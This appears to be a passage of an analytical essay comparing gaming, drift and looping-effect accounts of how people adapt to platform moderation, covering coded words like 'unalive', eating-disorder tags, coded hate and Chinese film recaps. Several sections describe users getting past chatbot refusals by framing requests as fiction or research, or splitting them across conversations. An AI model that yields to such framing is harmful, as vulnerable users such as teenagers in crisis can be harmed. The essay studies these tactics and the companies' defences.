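| Chinese film recaps | Narrators | Partly real, largely guessed | A small share of words, then state policy | Douyin denied most of it, and the regulator banned distorted wording | Gaming in part, with a policy loop |
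| Coded hate | Far-right commenters | Real | Words and signs of membership | TikTok's rules prohibit hateful codes | Gaming in part |
| Requests as fiction | At least one teenager in crisis, and probably many others | Real | Stated purpose, then policy | OpenAI wrote stricter rules for teenagers | Gaming, with a policy loop |
| Requests as research | Security researchers and biologists | Real | Proof of identity, then access rules | Anthropic and OpenAI verified users, and Anthropic narrowed its classifiers | Gaming, with the costs reversed |
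| Judging the answer | OpenAI, more than its users | Real | Policy and training | OpenAI stopped relying mainly on apparent intent | A defence against gaming |
| Readings inside a model | Nobody outside the laboratory | None enforced on users | Wording of test requests | None needed yet | None |

### Where gaming fits and where it fails

The eating-disorder tags fit the gaming account best. The rule was real, a new spelling took almost no effort, and the variants grew more elaborate over the years. The account also predicts that the ban would hurt people offering help, because they needed strangers to find them. It doesn't explain why so few people used both the old and the new spellings.

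The fiction case fits the theory when the stated purpose is false, since adding a sentence about a novel takes little effort. But a novelist who mentions her novel after a refusal has also changed her features to get a better result, so the formula doesn't distinguish her from someone who lies. Telling gaming from clarification requires separate information about the person's real purpose, which the chatbot doesn't have.

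OpenAI's safe-completion training can be read as an attempt to remove the incentive to lie about a request's purpose. If a chatbot gives the same answer whatever purpose a user states, even an effortless lie gains the user nothing. GPT-5's answers probably still vary with the stated purpose, because that purpose is still part of the model's input. Users can also make changes that this rule doesn't cover, such as splitting a request across several conversations.

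Coded hate is a mixed case, because a code such as "88" helps its user avoid moderation and also marks them as an insider. Marking oneself as an insider is useful even where posts aren't moderated, so people might keep using the code after the classifier was removed.

The gaming account explains the film recaps least well. A narrator who gains more than he loses by altering the word for "murder" should alter it every time, yet the narrators left words about killing unaltered about 94% of the time. Uncertainty about the rule doesn't by itself explain why they altered such words only sometimes. If q is a narrator's estimate of the chance that a word will lose him his audience, he should alter it whenever 10q exceeds what he loses by altering it. His choice should then stay the same from one video to the next unless his estimate or that loss changes. Perhaps they change with every rumour about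 a colleague's lost video, but habit, carelessness and different assistants writing the captions are at least as likely to explain the variation.

The gaming account also predicts that people will take more care with disguise when more is at stake. But the narrators altered fewer words in videos with a paid advertisement. If their sponsors disliked odd spellings, an analyst could add that to the formula as a drawback of disguise. However, if analysts can add drawbacks after seeing the result, they can make the formula fit almost any result.

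### Imagined rules

The drift account has a different difficulty with "unalive", because D(θ) describes how data respond to the model a company deploys, while people who write "unalive" are responding to what they believe about the classifier. If TikTok replaced its classifier and nobody noticed, people would go on writing "unalive" as before. Measured against the real model, the sensitivity ε would be about zero, even though fear of moderation had changed how millions of people write.

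Hacking's work better accommodates beliefs with little or no basis. He contrasts child abuse with satanic ritual abuse, the subject of a national scare in Britain around 1990. An official inquiry examined every public allegation over six years and found evidence for none of them, but the idea had already prompted police investigations. Belief in a list of banned words could likewise change how people speak, even if no such list exists.

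People who act on such a belief can also create evidence for it, as happened when the success of the "music festival" videos made the plain ones look suppressed. LSE's *Looping effects in psychology* (2025) describes work by Alex Gillespie and Brady Wagoner that extends the idea of looping from classifications of people to psychological theories, some of which grow stronger as people act on them. Folk theories of moderation seem able to grow stronger in the same way.

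None of the three accounts explains "unalive" as pupils now use it. They say it aloud to each other, where no software monitors them, so they gain nothing by it. The basic drift model assumes that the same classifier always produces the same data, however long people have lived with it, so it cannot explain a word that persists after its original cause is gone, though Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that researchers have proposed extensions. Looping effects don't explain it either, because nobody has become a different kind of person by saying the word. It has entered the language, as euphemisms for death often do.

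A platform could tell these explanations apart by lifting a ban and announcing it. Without the announcement, people would keep following the rule they remembered. If people had been gaming the filter, they should return to the plain word fairly soon, since it reaches more readers. If they had grown attached to the coded word as a mark of belonging, they should keep using it. Chancellor's suggestion that Instagram make the banned tags searchable again would have allowed this test.

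### New kinds of users

Looping in Hacking's full sense, in which people come to experience themselves differently, is hard to find in any of the cases. The closest is the verified defender. Before 2026 no one could be turned down for Red Team Access. Now there are application forms, tiers, staff who judge the evidence, and people who dispute their decisions, so most of Hacking's five elements are present. But security researchers already had a profession before Anthropic began sorting them, and nothing suggests that being placed in a tier has changed how they see themselves.

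Teenagers on ChatGPT are an even weaker candidate for a looping effect. The age classifier sorts them without their asking, and they may game it by borrowing a parent's account. For a loop to occur, they would have to start behaving like the users OpenAI expects, and OpenAI would then have to revise its idea of a teenage user in response.

OpenAI's policy did show a looping effect. People presented requests about suicide as fiction, Adam Raine's parents sued, and OpenAI wrote a rule that covers teenagers' requests even when they are for stories. The parents and their lawyers did more to bring this about than any change in the users whom the rule describes. Khalidi allows for such cases, in which people other than those classified force the revision.

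None of the three accounts yet applies to the readings taken inside a model, because researchers wrote the reworded requests themselves. If a company began to block requests based on such readings, users would look for wording that changed the readings, and the gaming account would apply.

### Categories that serve advertisers or lawyers

Each of the three accounts applies most easily to a category that at first identified harmful conduct but did so less reliably as people adapted. A more cynical view is that some categories never tracked harm, because companies wrote them to please advertisers or to stay out of court.

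Suppose a holiday company doesn't want its advertisement beside any video about suicide, however responsible the video is. A platform that sells it space needs to detect every video on the subject. The word "suicide" is an excellent feature for that purpose, and a flag on a bereaved brother's video is correct, though he will think it came from a harm classifier that can't tell mourning from encouragement.

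This view fits parts of the record well. China's advertising law gives Douyin a legal reason, unrelated to harm, to worry about the word "first". TikTok's leaked instructions to suppress videos by people who were poor or "ugly" are hard to explain as protection from harm, although TikTok said they were meant to prevent bullying. The claim that YouTube withdrew advertising from videos with words such as "gay" is unproven, but it would also fit.

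Concern for advertisers explains the eating-disorder ban less well. A company that cared only about advertisers would have had little reason to exempt posts about recovery and awareness, as Instagram did. Meta's decision in 2025 to accept more missed violations in return for fewer wrongful removals also seems an odd way to reassure advertisers, though Meta may have been trying to satisfy other groups.

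Legal risk can also make a category track harm more closely. If the Raine lawsuit prompted OpenAI's stricter rules for teenagers, fear of liability made the company focus more on a real danger. A law against superlatives, by contrast, leads a platform to police superlatives. The motive is much the same in both cases, so we can't tell what a category tracks just from knowing that the company acted out of self-interest.

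The errors a company pays to correct are better evidence of what it wants to detect. Flagging a bereaved brother's video is a mistake if the platform wants to detect the promotion of suicide, so it should spend money on preventing that error, but a platform that is selling advertisers a setting free of any mention of suicide has no reason to. Published precision figures don't show which aim a platform has unless it also reports what reviewers counted as a correct flag.
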